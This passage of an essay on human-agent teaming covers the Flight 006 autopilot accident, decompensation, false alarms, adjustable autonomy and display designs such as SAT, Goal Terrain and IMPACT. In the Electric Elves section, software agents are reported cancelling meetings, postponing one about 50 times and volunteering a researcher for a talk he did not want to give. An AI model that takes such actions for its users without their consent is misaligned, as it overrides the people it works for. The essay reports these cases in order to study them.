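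For most of the time before the upset, the captain's main instruments looked normal apart from the airspeed. The heading changed by only about 4° in almost three minutes, and the artificial horizon showed level or nearly level wings. Only the control wheel showed the worsening situation, but pilots did not normally include it in their instrument scan, and the captain did not have his hands on it. The NTSB concluded that he had been outside the "control loop" for 3 minutes and 40 seconds, and that the autopilot had "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control.

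The NTSB found that the probable cause was the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor his instruments, with his over-reliance on the autopilot contributing. It did not blame the autopilot's design. It considered fatigue, since it was after two in the morning in Taipei, but found that the evidence did not support it as a cause. The crew had more than enough time to respond. The same engine had lost power on two earlier flights, and those crews had dealt with it without further incident. According to the captain's training manual, pilots were to trim the rudder until the control wheel was roughly centred before disengaging the autopilot.

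So a captain who followed the manual could have prevented the accident without any new warning. But the lead-time condition explains why having enough time did not help this captain. The autopilot reached its limit 61 seconds after the engine flamed out, and the captain took over 67 seconds after that. He could not use those two minutes to correct the roll because he did not know he needed to. A warning when the wheel reached 20° would have left him 33 seconds to apply the rudder before the autopilot reached its limit.

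### Systems that compensate until they cannot

David Woods, one of the researchers who described automation surprises, calls this pattern *decompensation*. In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (2018), he lists it as one of three ways systems break down. Disturbances mount until the system has used up its capacity to respond. Such breakdowns also occur beyond machines, and *Basic Patterns in How Adaptive Systems Fail*, by Woods and Branlat, illustrates them with examples from urban firefighting and crisis management.

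Decompensation has two phases. In the first, the system compensates for a growing disturbance, so its results stay normal while its effort increases. In the second, it reaches its limit, which Woods (2019) calls saturation, and its results can deteriorate very quickly because the whole accumulated disturbance takes effect. Someone who watches only the results will see little wrong in the first phase, when options for helping may already be disappearing, and may have no time to act in the second.

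A simple forecast of saturation is

*time left = (capacity − capacity in use) ÷ rate at which use is growing*

On Flight 006, the wheel turned from 7° to 20° in the 30 seconds before 10:13:10, which left 2.9° before its limit. At that rate it would have reached the limit in about 7 seconds, but it slowed down and took 33. At 10:12:30, 12 seconds before the engine flamed out, the wheel had settled at 7°, so the formula would have predicted no trouble.

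A dial that showed the autopilot using 20 of its 22.9 degrees would probably have been enough for the captain of Flight 006, and designers should display remaining capacity wherever they can measure it. In the convoy, however, present status is not enough. At minute 9, the robot on the tarmac has plenty of spare capacity and is making no unusual effort. Its difficulty lies 60 metres ahead, so the scout needs a forecast to learn of it in time.

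### What the agent can disclose

The autopilot on Flight 006 controlled the wheel, and the flight recorder stored the wheel's position, so the aircraft's systems contained the information the captain lacked. The robot likewise has its map, its speed on different surfaces and its remaining route. A scout could use these to work out when the robot will finish, but would have to put aside other work to do so.

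MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, has turned this idea into advice for engineers. Its *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes seeing what an automated partner is doing from seeing what it intends and what will happen if things continue as they are. It calls the second *predictability* and describes it as the forward-looking extension of the first. It also recommends that automation alert people, without being asked, when it meets an obstacle to their goals. The lead-time condition is stricter, since a robot that waits until it meets the rubble will report it too late for the deadline to be met.

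This fourth premise is the least secure. It holds for a robot with a good map and a record of its own speed, but it is weaker for an agent that cannot assess itself well, such as a language-model agent with no separate model of its task. Sometimes the person knows more than the agent. A scout who grew up nearby may know that the road floods every spring, and should then warn the robot.

### Wrong forecasts and false alarms

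Forecasts of trouble will often be wrong, but the harm depends on how people act on them. If the robot predicts a delay that never comes, a scout who sends the second robot has wasted a trip. Diverting the convoy for nothing is worse, and stopping it in the open could get people killed. An early, uncertain forecast is therefore most useful for small, reversible precautions. The scout can wait for better evidence before doing anything more drastic.

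False alarms are a more serious objection because people may learn to ignore the warnings. Even a fairly accurate forecast can produce mostly false alarms if the difficulty is rare. Suppose that 2% of searches run badly late. The robot predicts 90% of these delays, but it also predicts a delay in 5% of the searches that would have finished on time. The probability that a warning is correct is

*(0.02 × 0.9) ÷ (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.27*

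In 1,000 searches, the scout would receive 18 correct warnings and 49 false ones. If the same robot worked only on roads where 20% of searches ran late, 82% of its warnings would be correct. So a designer who tests a warning system on unusually difficult roads will overestimate how well it will do on ordinary ones.

Warning earlier usually means warning on weaker evidence. Suppose that on the ordinary roads the robot still catches 90% of delays, but wrongly predicts a delay in 10% of the good searches if it decides at minute 0, and in only 1% if it waits until it reaches the rubble. Waiting would raise the share of warnings that are correct from 16% to 65%, but the warnings would come too late to send the second robot. Designers choosing a warning threshold therefore have to consider which remedies will still be available, as well as accuracy.

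Some evidence from driving suggests that a warning can come too early. Liang and colleagues describe an inverted U, in which results improve as drivers get more time than they need to take over, then worsen when they get far too much. They cite Huang and Pitts (2022), who argue that drivers may mistake a very early request to take over for a false alarm and not respond. Liang and colleagues present the curve as a qualitative pattern and do not calculate where it peaks.

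A request to take the wheel also differs from a forecast. If a car asks its driver to take over while the road ahead looks clear, the request seems mistaken. A forecast such as "I will probably need help in ten minutes" does not, because it gives the driver no reason to expect a problem yet. The robot could use quiet messages for distant or unlikely difficulties and keep its alarm for the last moment when the scout can still respond.

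### Complacency and surprises

If the robot's forecasts are usually accurate, the scout may stop looking for trouble and will then miss whatever the robot fails to predict. A warning system is a kind of automation, so the lumberjack effect should apply to it too.

Whether the team is still better off depends on how many difficulties each member would catch. Suppose that 20 searches in 1,000 run late, and that a scout without forecasts would spot 10 of these delays in time. A robot that predicts 90% of them catches 18, so the team gains even if the scout stops looking. A robot that predicts only 40% catches 8, so the team does worse than with no forecasts if the scout relies on it completely. If the scout keeps looking and spots half of what the robot misses, the team catches 19 delays with the better robot and 14 with the worse one, so even poor forecasts can help when the scout stays attentive.

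Some difficulties are impossible to foresee, but the robot can still report the limits of what it knows, for example that it has no pictures of the road beyond the next bend. The scout then knows that the absence of a warning doesn't mean the road is clear.

To deal with surprises, the team also needs spare capacity, such as a second robot that waits near the far end of the road and would appear to be doing nothing on most days. Woods uses the term "graceful extensibility" for a system's ability to stretch when events exceed what it can normally handle. He warns that organisations under pressure to produce more tend to cut the resources that provide this ability, without realising what they are for.

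If no warning could come early enough for a person to respond, the machine has to act by itself. Some US Air Force fighters have a system that takes over the controls when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. The National Academies committee reports that the system has saved several lives, although it may make pilots more complacent.

### When to hand over a decision

An agent that foresees a difficulty may also need someone to decide what to do about it. Research on *adjustable autonomy* studies when an agent should make a decision itself and when it should pass the decision to a person. Under older rules, the agent handed over the decision whenever, for example, it was uncertain or a mistake could do serious harm. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, found that choosing only once whether to hand over worked badly in teams, because the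 person might not answer while others were waiting.

Researchers on a project called Electric Elves used software agents in their own office. Each researcher had an agent, called Friday, that rescheduled meetings, ordered lunch and found speakers. At first, an agent that had learned to leave a decision to its user waited indefinitely for an answer, while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The team then had agents decide for themselves after five minutes. One agent cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out. Another postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. Tambe's agent cancelled his meeting with the division director, and on another occasion it volunteered him for a presentation that he didn't want to give.

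The new rule weighs the quality of a decision against the cost of waiting for it. If a team member makes the decision at time *t*, its value is

*EU(t) = EQ(t) − W(t)*

where *EQ* is the expected quality of that member's decision and *W* is the cost to the team of having waited. The agent doesn't know when, or whether, the person will answer, so it averages this value over the possible response times. It then compares whole strategies. *H(5)A*, for example, means asking the human, waiting up to five minutes and then letting the agent decide. A strategy can also include an action *D* that buys time at a price, such as postponing the meeting.

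Suppose a robot has to choose a way through the rubble. The scout's choice would be worth 100 points and the robot's own choice 60. Each minute of waiting deducts 5 points, up to a total of 100. The scout has a 50% chance of answering after 2 minutes, a 40% chance of answering after 10 minutes, and a 10% chance of never answering. The robot can have the convoy slow down, which deducts 8 points but prevents any further deduction for waiting until minute 10.

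| Strategy | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Ask the scout and wait indefinitely | 55 |
| Decide alone at once | 60 |
| Ask, then decide alone after 2 minutes | 70 |
| Ask, slow the convoy after 2 minutes, decide alone after 10 | 82 |
| Ask 10 minutes before the decision is due | 96 |

The last line shows the benefit of foresight. If the robot asks ten minutes early, the scout can take the full ten minutes to answer, and the robot doesn't have to slow the convoy while it waits. The robot has to decide alone only in the 10% of cases where no answer comes.

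Scerri and colleagues used a standard method for planning under uncertainty to find the best strategy, and ran it continuously for several months. They report that it made thousands of sensible decisions, often passing control back and forth when a user didn't reply. Users still wanted some say, so the researchers let them forbid particular actions or reserve certain decisions for themselves.

The rule depends on good estimates of *EQ*, which are hard to get for someone who is out of the loop. A person who has just looked up from other work may at first make worse decisions than the agent, then better ones as they catch up. The rule allows for this because *EQ* can change over time, but an agent that assumes the person is always the better judge will hand over too late. On Flight 006, the captain was far more capable than the autopilot, but by the time he took over, the aircraft had already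 rolled through 64° and he had no time to work out why.

Mirsky and colleagues suggest using such rules to govern when language-model agents act, ask for information, seek permission or return control. They note that the calculation would also have to cover uncertain tool results and whether an action is reversible. Some actions may already be under way by the time a person replies. An agent that has sent half a batch of emails can't offer its user the same choice it could have offered before sending the first.

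## Designs that show current and expected future states

Researchers and engineers have proposed several ways to show an agent's teammates its forecasts, along with its goals, plans and progress. The proposals differ in what they show, where the information comes from and what a person can do with it. Some are working displays, others are instructions for designing displays, and one exists only as a drawing.

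### The SAT model

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, set out what an agent's display should contain. Their model, usually called SAT, borrows Endsley's three levels of situation awareness and lists the information that supports each one:

- *Level 1, what the agent is doing*: its current state, goals, intentions, progress and proposed actions.
- *Level 2, why it is doing it*: its reasoning and the constraints it has considered, such as terrain, fuel, risk and the trade-offs between alternatives.
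- *Level 3, what it expects to happen*: the likely consequences, the chance of success or failure, its own reliability in these conditions, and how uncertain all of this is.

At minute 10 of the convoy mission, the ground robot's level 1 message might be "600 of 1,000 metres searched". Level 2 would add "rubble ahead, so I expect to search 20 metres a minute". The scout would have no clear reason to act until level 3 added "finished at minute 30, give or take 3 minutes, which is after the convoy arrives".

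In Endsley's account, people build each level of awareness on the one below, but the SAT levels are separate. Chen and colleagues point out that someone in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its expected outcome. A scout running for cover can use a drone's message "I am leaving my post and you will be unguarded for four minutes" without hearing the reason. But without the reason, which is level 2, the scout can't spot a bad assumption by the drone, such as that the scout is already behind a wall.

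A single display can cover more than one level. In a fuel display that Chen and colleagues describe, a grid of squares stands for a full tank. Coloured blocks show, in order, how much fuel each planned job will use, and a red line marks the point at which the vehicle must refuel. When an operator considers another job, its squares appear on the grid. If they cross the line, the operator can see the problem before approving the plan, without doing arithmetic.

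*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) describes a fuller display for a simulated robot that carries supplies for an infantry squad. The robot decides whether to move on, go around an obstacle or take cover, and predicts how each action will affect its resources. Small icons show its goal, the most important factor in its decision (such as time), its expected use of resources and its arrival time. They also show the robot's estimate of what the squad is doing, so a soldier can notice if it is wrong without waiting for the robot to do something odd.

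In several experiments, people understood the agent better or made better decisions when SAT displays included projections. But a soldier who noticed a mistake on the squad robot's display could not correct it there. The researchers planned to add controls, and the 2018 paper extends the model to cover two-way communication.

The two-way version, called Dynamic SAT, treats the agent's goals and actions, its reasoning, and its projections as a loop. The plan the agent chooses determines which constraints matter and which outcomes are possible. If the actual outcome differs from the projection, the agent has to plan again. In one example, a vehicle projects that it will reach a road sign but gets stuck in mud on the way, so its goal changes to getting out.

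A person can intervene at any point in the loop. The scout could change the robot's plan by telling it to start from the far end. The scout could also correct its reasoning by telling it that engineers cleared the rubble this morning, or correct its projection by telling it that the convoy is running ten minutes late. Each correction should update the rest of the loop. If the rubble is gone, for instance, the robot should expect to move faster and finish earlier.

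The agent also needs to know the person's intent, constraints and overall objective, so each is responsible for keeping the other informed. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues expected two-way communication to reduce information overload, because people could specify what they need. They did not test this, and explaining one's reasoning to a machine also takes effort. They noted that a simple text box would require either extensive training for the person or an agent that understood ordinary language well. Language models have made the second option much more practical.

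SAT is less helpful with several machines. A scout with two robots and a drone would have to combine three sets of goals, reasons and projections, none of which would directly show whether the convoy can get through. Carraway and colleagues also object that the original model does not cover how to highlight changes or support negotiation between teammates.

### Goal Terrain

Carraway and colleagues therefore propose a display organised around the team's goals. They call it Goal Terrain, and it has four main parts:

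- *The plan*: the goals and subgoals that matter to the viewer, their relative priorities, which goals depend on others, the people and equipment assigned to them, constraints such as deadlines, and expectations such as the weather forecast or the absence of enemy forces.
- *Differences between the plan and reality*: for example, a task that is running late, a missing piece of equipment or an unexpected enemy.
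- *Effects on the goals*: the updated chance of reaching each goal, the changes that have lowered it, the risks, and the areas where missing information makes the forecast uncertain.
- *Alternatives*: other ways to reach a goal that is in trouble, with the expected outcome of each.

Before the mission, someone enters the team's plan: its goals, each member's responsibilities and constraints, the convoy's arrival time and the number of packages the team expects to find. A software agent then compares the plan with what happens and alerts the people affected by any differences. They can choose one of the alternatives it offers, or loosen a constraint to create more. The machines can consult the same plan, so a robot could look up which goals depend on its work instead of asking the scout.

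Suppose the team expects one package, and only one of its ground robots carries disposal equipment. Under the plan, that robot will dispose of the package by minute 18, and a final two-minute check will clear the road at minute 20. The convoy arrives at minute 25, and the display shows a 90% chance that the road will be clear by then. At minute 11, the drone finds a second package.

The display would now show two packages instead of one, and no free disposal equipment until minute 18. If the second package is live, the robot will need 2 minutes to reach it, 10 to dispose of it and 2 for the final check, so the road won't be clear until minute 32. If the package is harmless, the original schedule still holds. The other robot can find out by minute 16. If 40% of such packages are harmless, the chance of a clear road at minute 25 falls from 90% to

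*0.9 × 0.4 = 36%*

The convoy's goal of reaching its destination safely and on time depends on the road, so its chance would fall too. The display would add new subgoals for inspecting and disposing of the second package, and offer alternatives:

| Alternative | Chance that the road is clear when the convoy arrives | Delay to the convoy | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep to the plan | 36% | None if the road is clear | The convoy may have to stop in the open |
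| Send a second disposal crew and slow the convoy | 82% | 5 minutes | Uses up the reserve crew |
| Only slow the convoy | 88% | 10 minutes | More time on the road |
| Divert the convoy | Doesn't apply | 15 minutes | Nobody has searched the other road |

The two middle figures are based on the assumption that the road will certainly be clear in time if the package is harmless. If it is live, the second crew is assumed to have a 70% chance of finishing in time, and the robot an 80% chance with ten extra minutes.

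Slowing the convoy looks like the best first step, because the convoy can speed up again if the package proves harmless. Diverting it can't wait for the inspection at minute 16, since the convoy passes the junction at minute 14. A display like Goal Terrain could help most with this decision. If the scout again needs four minutes to respond, the response will come at minute 15, too late to divert the convoy. If the display cuts the time to notice and understand the problem to a few seconds, the scout can respond by about minute 13.

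I supplied the numbers in this example, and Carraway and colleagues do not explain how the software would calculate them. The software would need a good estimate of each machine's chance of success from the machine itself, and data on things like how often packages are harmless. It would also have to account for shared causes. Heavy rain might slow the disposal robot, the reserve crew and the convoy at once, which would make the alternatives less independent than they appear.

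The display can only detect departures from expectations that somebody has entered. If nobody recorded that the team expected one package, the display would not detect a second as a change. The diversion could look safer than it is if nobody entered the condition of the alternative road. The scout would also have to do the work of keeping the plan up to date if the machines can't.

Goal Terrain was a proposal with a rough concept drawing. Carraway and colleagues left it to later researchers to build a version for a particular use and test whether it helps teams understand each other, replan and adapt. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

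### Coactive design

Showing everything on Goal Terrain's list could easily overload the scout. Coactive design, Johnson and colleagues' method, helps designers narrow the list by starting with how team members depend on each other. For each dependency, designers work out how far members need to see each other's status (observability), foresee each other's actions (predictability) and influence what the others do (directability).

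The designer works this out with an *interdependence analysis table*. Its rows list the abilities a task requires, and its columns list who could perform the task and who could support them. Colours show how well each could do so. A performer is marked green if they can do the job alone, yellow if they can do it alone but not reliably, orange if they have some of the ability but not enough, and red if they have none. A supporter is marked green if they could make the work more efficient, yellow if they could make it more reliable, orange if the work can't succeed without them, and red if they can't help.

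Johnson and colleagues work through an example from the roboticist Terrence Fong, in which a robot has to judge whether it can drive past an obstacle:

| Required ability | Robot as performer | Person as supporter | Requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge whether an obstacle is passable | Yellow | Yellow | The person can see the obstacle (observability). The robot asks for help before it proceeds (predictability). The person's answer changes what the robot does (directability). |

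Fong's robot met these requirements by sending a picture of the obstacle to a handheld computer with a yes-or-no question. If no answer came in time, the robot decided for itself. A constant video feed would also have let the person see the obstacle, but the person would have had to watch it.

This row requires no forecast, because the robot asks for help only after it meets an obstacle. To give the scout more warning, a designer could add a row for judging whether the search will finish before the convoy arrives. The robot would be yellow in that row because its map might be out of date, and a scout who knows the area would also be yellow. The robot would then have to show its planned route and expected finishing time at the start, and the scout would need a way to correct the map or change the route. The method can therefore produce a display of future difficulties only if the designer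 includes foreseeing them as a task.

Johnson and colleagues used coactive design in a 2013 contest run by DARPA, in which teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot. In one task, the robot had to pick up a hose, attach it to a spigot and turn a valve. The robot's arm was hard to move because it had many joints and the operator couldn't easily tell which positions it could reach. The team added a virtual arm that the operator could drag into position on screen before the real one moved. The virtual arm was green if the robot could reach that position and red if it couldn't, so it showed both the next action and a limit on the robot's ability.

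The operator used the virtual arm for 99% of arm commands in the five hose runs. The other 1% controlled individual joints, and the team would have failed three of the five runs without them. A designer who looked only at how often people used each control would have removed the individual joint controls.

Their team won with 52 points to the runner-up's 39. This shows that the method can contribute to a very good system, but not how much it contributed, because the teams also differed in their walking software, in their operators and in many other ways.

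### MITRE's requirements for engineers

The MITRE guide by McDermott and colleagues turns research on teamwork into requirements that engineers can adapt. For intentions, it requires an automated partner to communicate:

- its status and what it intends to do;
- changes as it adapts to the situation;
- what it is capable of in different situations;
- its projections of future states and how uncertain they are.

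For anticipating events, the guide requires the system to alert people when past data suggest an event is likely, and to warn them when a situation makes human error likely. The second kind of alert forecasts a difficulty for the person rather than for the system. In one example, equipment that fails only once every ten years develops a fault. The system reminds the maintenance worker that the repair is rare and complicated, and suggests reviewing the procedure first.

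Alerts must give the operator enough time and information to intervene, and must interrupt only when appropriate. For example, an assistant should immediately report a missed step in a life-critical process, but hold back new sensor information for the two minutes until the process is complete.

In one of the guide's examples, a ground vehicle reports that a missing bridge will slow it down and make it late, which tells its partner both the cause of the problem and its effect on the goal. In another, a system shows a mission timeline marked with the latest time a decision can be made. The scout's timeline could have one such mark for each remedy.

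The display for the fighter jets' automatic ground-collision avoidance system is even simpler. Two chevrons move towards each other as the danger grows, and when their tips touch, the system takes over. The pilot can judge how soon that will happen without reading a number.

Many of the requirements are too vague to test as written. "Enough time to allow the operator to intervene effectively" could mean two seconds for a pilot or an hour for a supply officer. According to the guide, engineers should fill in such details by interviewing experts, with an absolute minimum of three to five for each role. For the scout team, a testable version might require the robot to report an expected delay at least four minutes before the second robot has to leave.

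Some requirements can also conflict, such as giving early warnings and keeping false alarms low. The guide does not rank its requirements or provide a formula for resolving these conflicts, so an engineer still has to decide which missed warnings would matter most.

### Play-calling in IMPACT

IMPACT, a US Air Force research system, applies some of these ideas in a full control station. Draper, Calhoun and colleagues (2017), in *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)*, report that it helped manage a dozen simulated vehicles defending a military base. The operator gives most instructions by "calling a play". A play is a template for a task, such as searching a route with a certain number of aircraft and ground vehicles.

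Frost, Ruff and Behymer (2022), in *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface*, describe what happens when an operator calls a play to watch a building from the air:

1. A software agent recommends an aircraft, based on factors such as travel time and fuel use.
2. A planning program works out the best route, avoiding no-fly zones.
3. Another program monitors the play and alerts the operator if, for example, the aircraft won't arrive on time.

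The operator can change the constraints the agent considers or ask for the reasons behind a plan. Calling a play conveys the operator's intent in a few words, and the recommended aircraft and route show the agent's intent. Both know roughly what a play involves, so neither has to explain every step.

The warning in the third step is a forecast, because it can come while the aircraft is still flying normally. *Visualization Methods for Communicating Unmanned Vehicle Plan Status* (Behymer, Ruff and colleagues, 2015) instead describes a tool that alerts the operator when a vehicle has departed from its plan. Such an alert would miss a vehicle that is following a bad plan exactly, and it could report a detour that doesn't affect the arrival time.

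IMPACT also has a Task Manager that shows the operator's work as icons in rows, with the most important tasks at the top. In the original version, the circle around each icon showed whether the task belonged to the operator, a teammate or both. Clicking an icon opened a list of subtasks, which the operator could reassign to a teammate.

Of the 24 people who tried this version, half worked with a human teammate and half with an autonomous one. On average, they rated its appearance, icons, priorities and clarity between 4.0 and 4.5 out of 5. But they wanted to see how far along each task was without opening it, and to tell more quickly who was doing what. Frost and colleagues added a bar under each icon that fills in as subtasks are completed, and replaced the circles with a column for each person's tasks. Participants disagreed on whether to show teammates' tasks, though all wanted to be able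 to see them, so the researchers hid teammates' columns by default. They had not yet tested the new version.

The bar's percentage can mislead if the slowest subtask comes last. Plays also cover only situations that designers have prepared for. A scout could call a play to search the road, but might find none for a road with two packages, one disposal robot and a convoy eleven minutes away. The scout would then need to build a new plan or compare alternatives as in Goal Terrain.

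### Plans from language-model agents

Language-model agents don't need a fixed list of plays, because they can write a new plan for each request. Their plans are usually in ordinary sentences, which people can edit without special training. One example is Magentic-UI, a prototype that Microsoft Research released in 2025 for tasks such as browsing websites and writing code. It proposes a list of steps before it starts, which the user can add to, delete from or rewrite before approving. The user can also interrupt it or take over the browser, and it asks for approval before actions that may be hard to undo.

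Other agents from 2025 use parts of this approach. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, has a plan mode in which it reads a project's files and proposes changes, but does not make them until the user approves. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent asks for permission before consequential actions such as purchases. OpenAI's deep research feature could ask the user about unclear points before starting a long search.

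Most of these plans show what the agent intends to do and in what order, but not how long each step will take, how likely it is to fail or what would happen if it did. Ticking off steps as the agent completes them adds a record of progress, but no forecast of the remaining steps.

When an agent asks for approval, the user learns about one action, often just before it happens. The user can still stop a purchase, but it may be too late to choose a better way of doing the whole task. A question before work starts is more useful because it reveals something the agent doesn't know while every option is still open. The question is a forecast only if the agent also explains what could go wrong, for example, "If you don't have access to the database, I can finish only the first two steps."

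Cognition's programming agent, Devin, comes closer to a forecast. In 2025, Cognition added a green, yellow or red rating of Devin's confidence that it could complete a task. A user could give Devin the green tasks and look more closely at the red ones. But the colour doesn't show where the difficulty lies, or whether "complete" means that the program runs or that it does what the user wanted. Like any self-assessment, the rating also needs checking against results.

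Suppose the scout asks a language-model agent to use the drone to search three buildings for a detonator. A typical plan might be:

1. Search the north building.
2. Search the middle building.
3. Search the south building.
4. Return to guard the scout.

The scout can approve this plan or change the order, but may not realise that the drone has enough battery for only two buildings and the flight back. A better plan would add: "I expect to finish the first two buildings in nine minutes. I will probably have to skip the third, and you will be unguarded until I return." The scout could then drop the south building, send a robot there or wait under cover.

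The agent should not make up these figures. Designers could take the flight time from the drone's planning software and the chance of success from its record on similar searches, and have the language model put the results into words. They would also have to make the plan on the screen update whenever the agent changes course.

### How the designs compare

The table compares what each design shows, or what it requires for the two design methods. The entries for language-model agents describe plan interfaces typical of 2025.

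| Design | Goals | Priorities | Intent | Progress | Limits | Projections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | Agent's current goal | Main factor in its decision | Planned actions | Current status | Constraints and reliability | Outcomes, chance of success and uncertainty |
| Goal Terrain | Team's goals, subgoals and dependencies | Relative priority of each goal | Assigned tasks | Gap between plan and reality | Resources and constraints | Chance of reaching each goal, and alternatives |
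| Coactive design | Tasks to analyse | No separate entry | Where a teammate depends on it | Where a teammate depends on it | Ability of each member | Only if the designer includes them |
| MITRE guide | Agent's and team's goals | Operator can change them | Required | Required | Abilities in the current situation | Required, with uncertainty and early alerts |
| IMPACT | Purpose of each play | Tasks ranked by importance | Chosen vehicle and route | Completed subtasks | Fuel, travel time and no-fly zones | Late arrival |
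| Language-model agents | User's request | Usually only the order of steps | Proposed steps and actions awaiting approval | Completed steps | Questions, sometimes a confidence rating | Rare |

The designs are weakest on priorities, because a ranked list can't express a rule such as "search for a detonator only while the scout is under cover". Language-model agents have an advantage, since the scout can state the rule in a sentence. The agent would still have to show how it has interpreted the rule, and a good check would be to ask what it will do if the scout leaves cover halfway through the search.

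Goal Terrain's projections are the most useful for the scout because they concern the team's goals and compare remedies. IMPACT's forecast of a late arrival is narrower, but it runs in a working system. A sensible first version for the scout team would therefore forecast only the time when the road will be clear, show the latest time to use each remedy, and let the scout look up a robot's reasons when something looks wrong.

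## What experiments show about displaying predictions and uncertainty

SAT, Goal Terrain and similar designs are based on the idea that people work better with an agent when they can see what it expects to happen. Researchers have tested this mainly by giving people the same task with more or less information about the agent. Showing more information usually helped, but it is less clear whether the predictions were responsible, and displaying uncertainty had mixed effects.

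### What counts as an improvement

A display can improve one outcome and worsen another, so it matters which of these an experiment measured:

- *Liking*: whether people find the display easy and pleasant to use, which researchers often call perceived usability.
- *Trust*: how willing people say they are to rely on the agent.
- *Calibrated trust*: whether their willingness to rely on the agent matches how well it performs in the conditions at hand.
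- *Correct acceptance*: how often people follow good advice.
- *Correct rejection*: how often people overrule bad advice.
- *Team performance*: how well the person and the agent do together.

Suppose a robot recommends 100 routes to the scout, 80 safe and 20 unsafe. With a plain display, the scout accepts 60 safe routes and 10 unsafe ones, making 70 correct decisions. With a new display full of confident forecasts, the scout accepts 76 safe routes and 16 unsafe ones, making 80 correct decisions. Correct acceptances and total correct decisions both rise, and the scout would probably report more trust. But if an unsafe route can kill someone, the new display is worse, because the scout takes six more unsafe routes.

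A display can also take time and effort to use. Bhaskara's review for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, therefore covers response time and workload as well as performance, situation awareness and usability.

### Choosing plans for unmanned vehicles

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) had people direct several kinds of unmanned vehicle from a computer. For each mission, an agent recommended a best and a second-best plan. Every participant did 24 missions, eight at each of three levels of transparency. The agent was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report.

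Performance, trust and perceived usability all rose with the level of transparency. Workload did not rise, whether the researchers measured it objectively or asked participants about it, and people took no longer to respond. Earlier research, by contrast, had found that the benefits of transparency came with more work and slower responses.

Transparency is well suited to exposing the kind of mistakes the agent made in this experiment. Someone who knows that the commander wants speed, and can see that the agent chose its plan to save fuel, can spot the problem. Transparency would help much less with a mistake the agent couldn't detect, because the display would contain the same mistake.

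In *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (2020), Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues used a similar task, in which an agent helped people defend a base with a team of different vehicles. They looked at performance, response time, workload and trust calibration. An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming* (2017), reports that transparency improved performance, usability and trust, but that showing uncertainty could harm usability and trust.

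*Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016) evaluated a display for managing unmanned vehicles. When the display included uncertainty, performance and reliance on key parts of the display rose, but usability seemed to fall. A related paper, *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017), summarises two experiments in which trust rose with transparency up to a point, but adding uncertainty did not raise it further.

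Lower trust can be appropriate, since people should have some doubts about an agent that is wrong in three missions out of eight. A company that chose between displays by asking users which they liked might remove the uncertainty information and lose the better performance. These papers are weaker evidence than the same number of independent studies would be, because the teams led by Mercado and Stowers shared several members and studied similar tasks.

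### Separating predictions from extra information

Most experiments with the SAT model add its levels cumulatively, so people see predictions only in the last condition, along with the agent's actions, its reasons and often its uncertainty. If people do best in that condition, the predictions may have helped, but so may having more information of any kind, or the signs of uncertainty may have made people more careful.

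A cumulative design also leaves out a prediction without the reasons, which may be all that a scout under fire has time to read. To find out whether that is enough, researchers would have to vary predictions and reasons independently:

| | Without a prediction | With a prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Without a reason | "600 metres searched" | "600 metres searched, finished at minute 30" |
| With a reason | "600 metres searched, rubble ahead" | "600 metres searched, rubble ahead, finished at minute 30" |

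Comparing the columns would show the effect of the prediction, and comparing the rows the effect of the reason. Another condition could add "give or take 3 minutes" to test the effect of stating uncertainty. To check that people weren't just responding to a longer message, the researchers could replace the prediction with something equally long but useless. Conlon and colleagues' 2022 experiment used randomly chosen confidence reports as this kind of control.

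Researchers also disagree about what belongs to each SAT level. In *Transparency in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (Patel, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2021), 18 students worked in pairs, using tablets to control nine real robots that moved objects. One display included a log of the other operators' last three commands. Patel and colleagues matched this log to level 3, the level for projections, although it lists only past actions. Averaging this experiment's results with those of an experiment on predicted arrival times would therefore combine the effects of two different kinds of information.

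Each pair tried four displays: one with no information, one with labels on the robots, one with panels around the edge of the screen, and one with both labels and panels. Participants felt they understood their human partner's intentions and the task's progress best with both, but they rated their overall trust highest with the panels alone. So adding information can improve people's awareness without making them trust the system more.

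### Showing the conflict behind a new route

Chien, Lewis and colleagues (2020) ran the experiment that comes closest to the four-way comparison, reported in *Influence of Culture, Transparency, Trust, and Degree of Automation on Automation Use*. They recruited 120 students each in the United States, Taiwan and Turkey. In two ten-minute sessions, each student managed five simulated drones, finding and attacking targets while keeping the drones away from hazards and from each other.

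Software predicted when two drones would come too close or when one would enter a hazardous area. It missed no dangers, but 10% of its alerts were false. The researchers divided the students into four groups:

- The *control* group had no help from the software.
- The *highlight* group saw the predicted conflict marked on the map, and had to steer around it themselves.
- The *re-route* group could click a button to accept a new path, but could see neither the path nor the conflict behind it.
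- The *combined* group had both the highlights and the button.

American and Turkish students accepted an average of 5.47 new paths when they could not see the predicted conflict and 13.18 when they could. The difference was much smaller in Taiwan, where the average rose from 11.25 to 14.67. Acceptance rates ranged from 22% of proposed paths in the Turkish re-route group to 79% in the Taiwanese combined group. Judging from the reported statistics, highlighting the conflict accounted for about 8% of the variation in acceptance across all three countries that remained after accounting for country and workload. The effect is useful, but individuals still differed a great deal.

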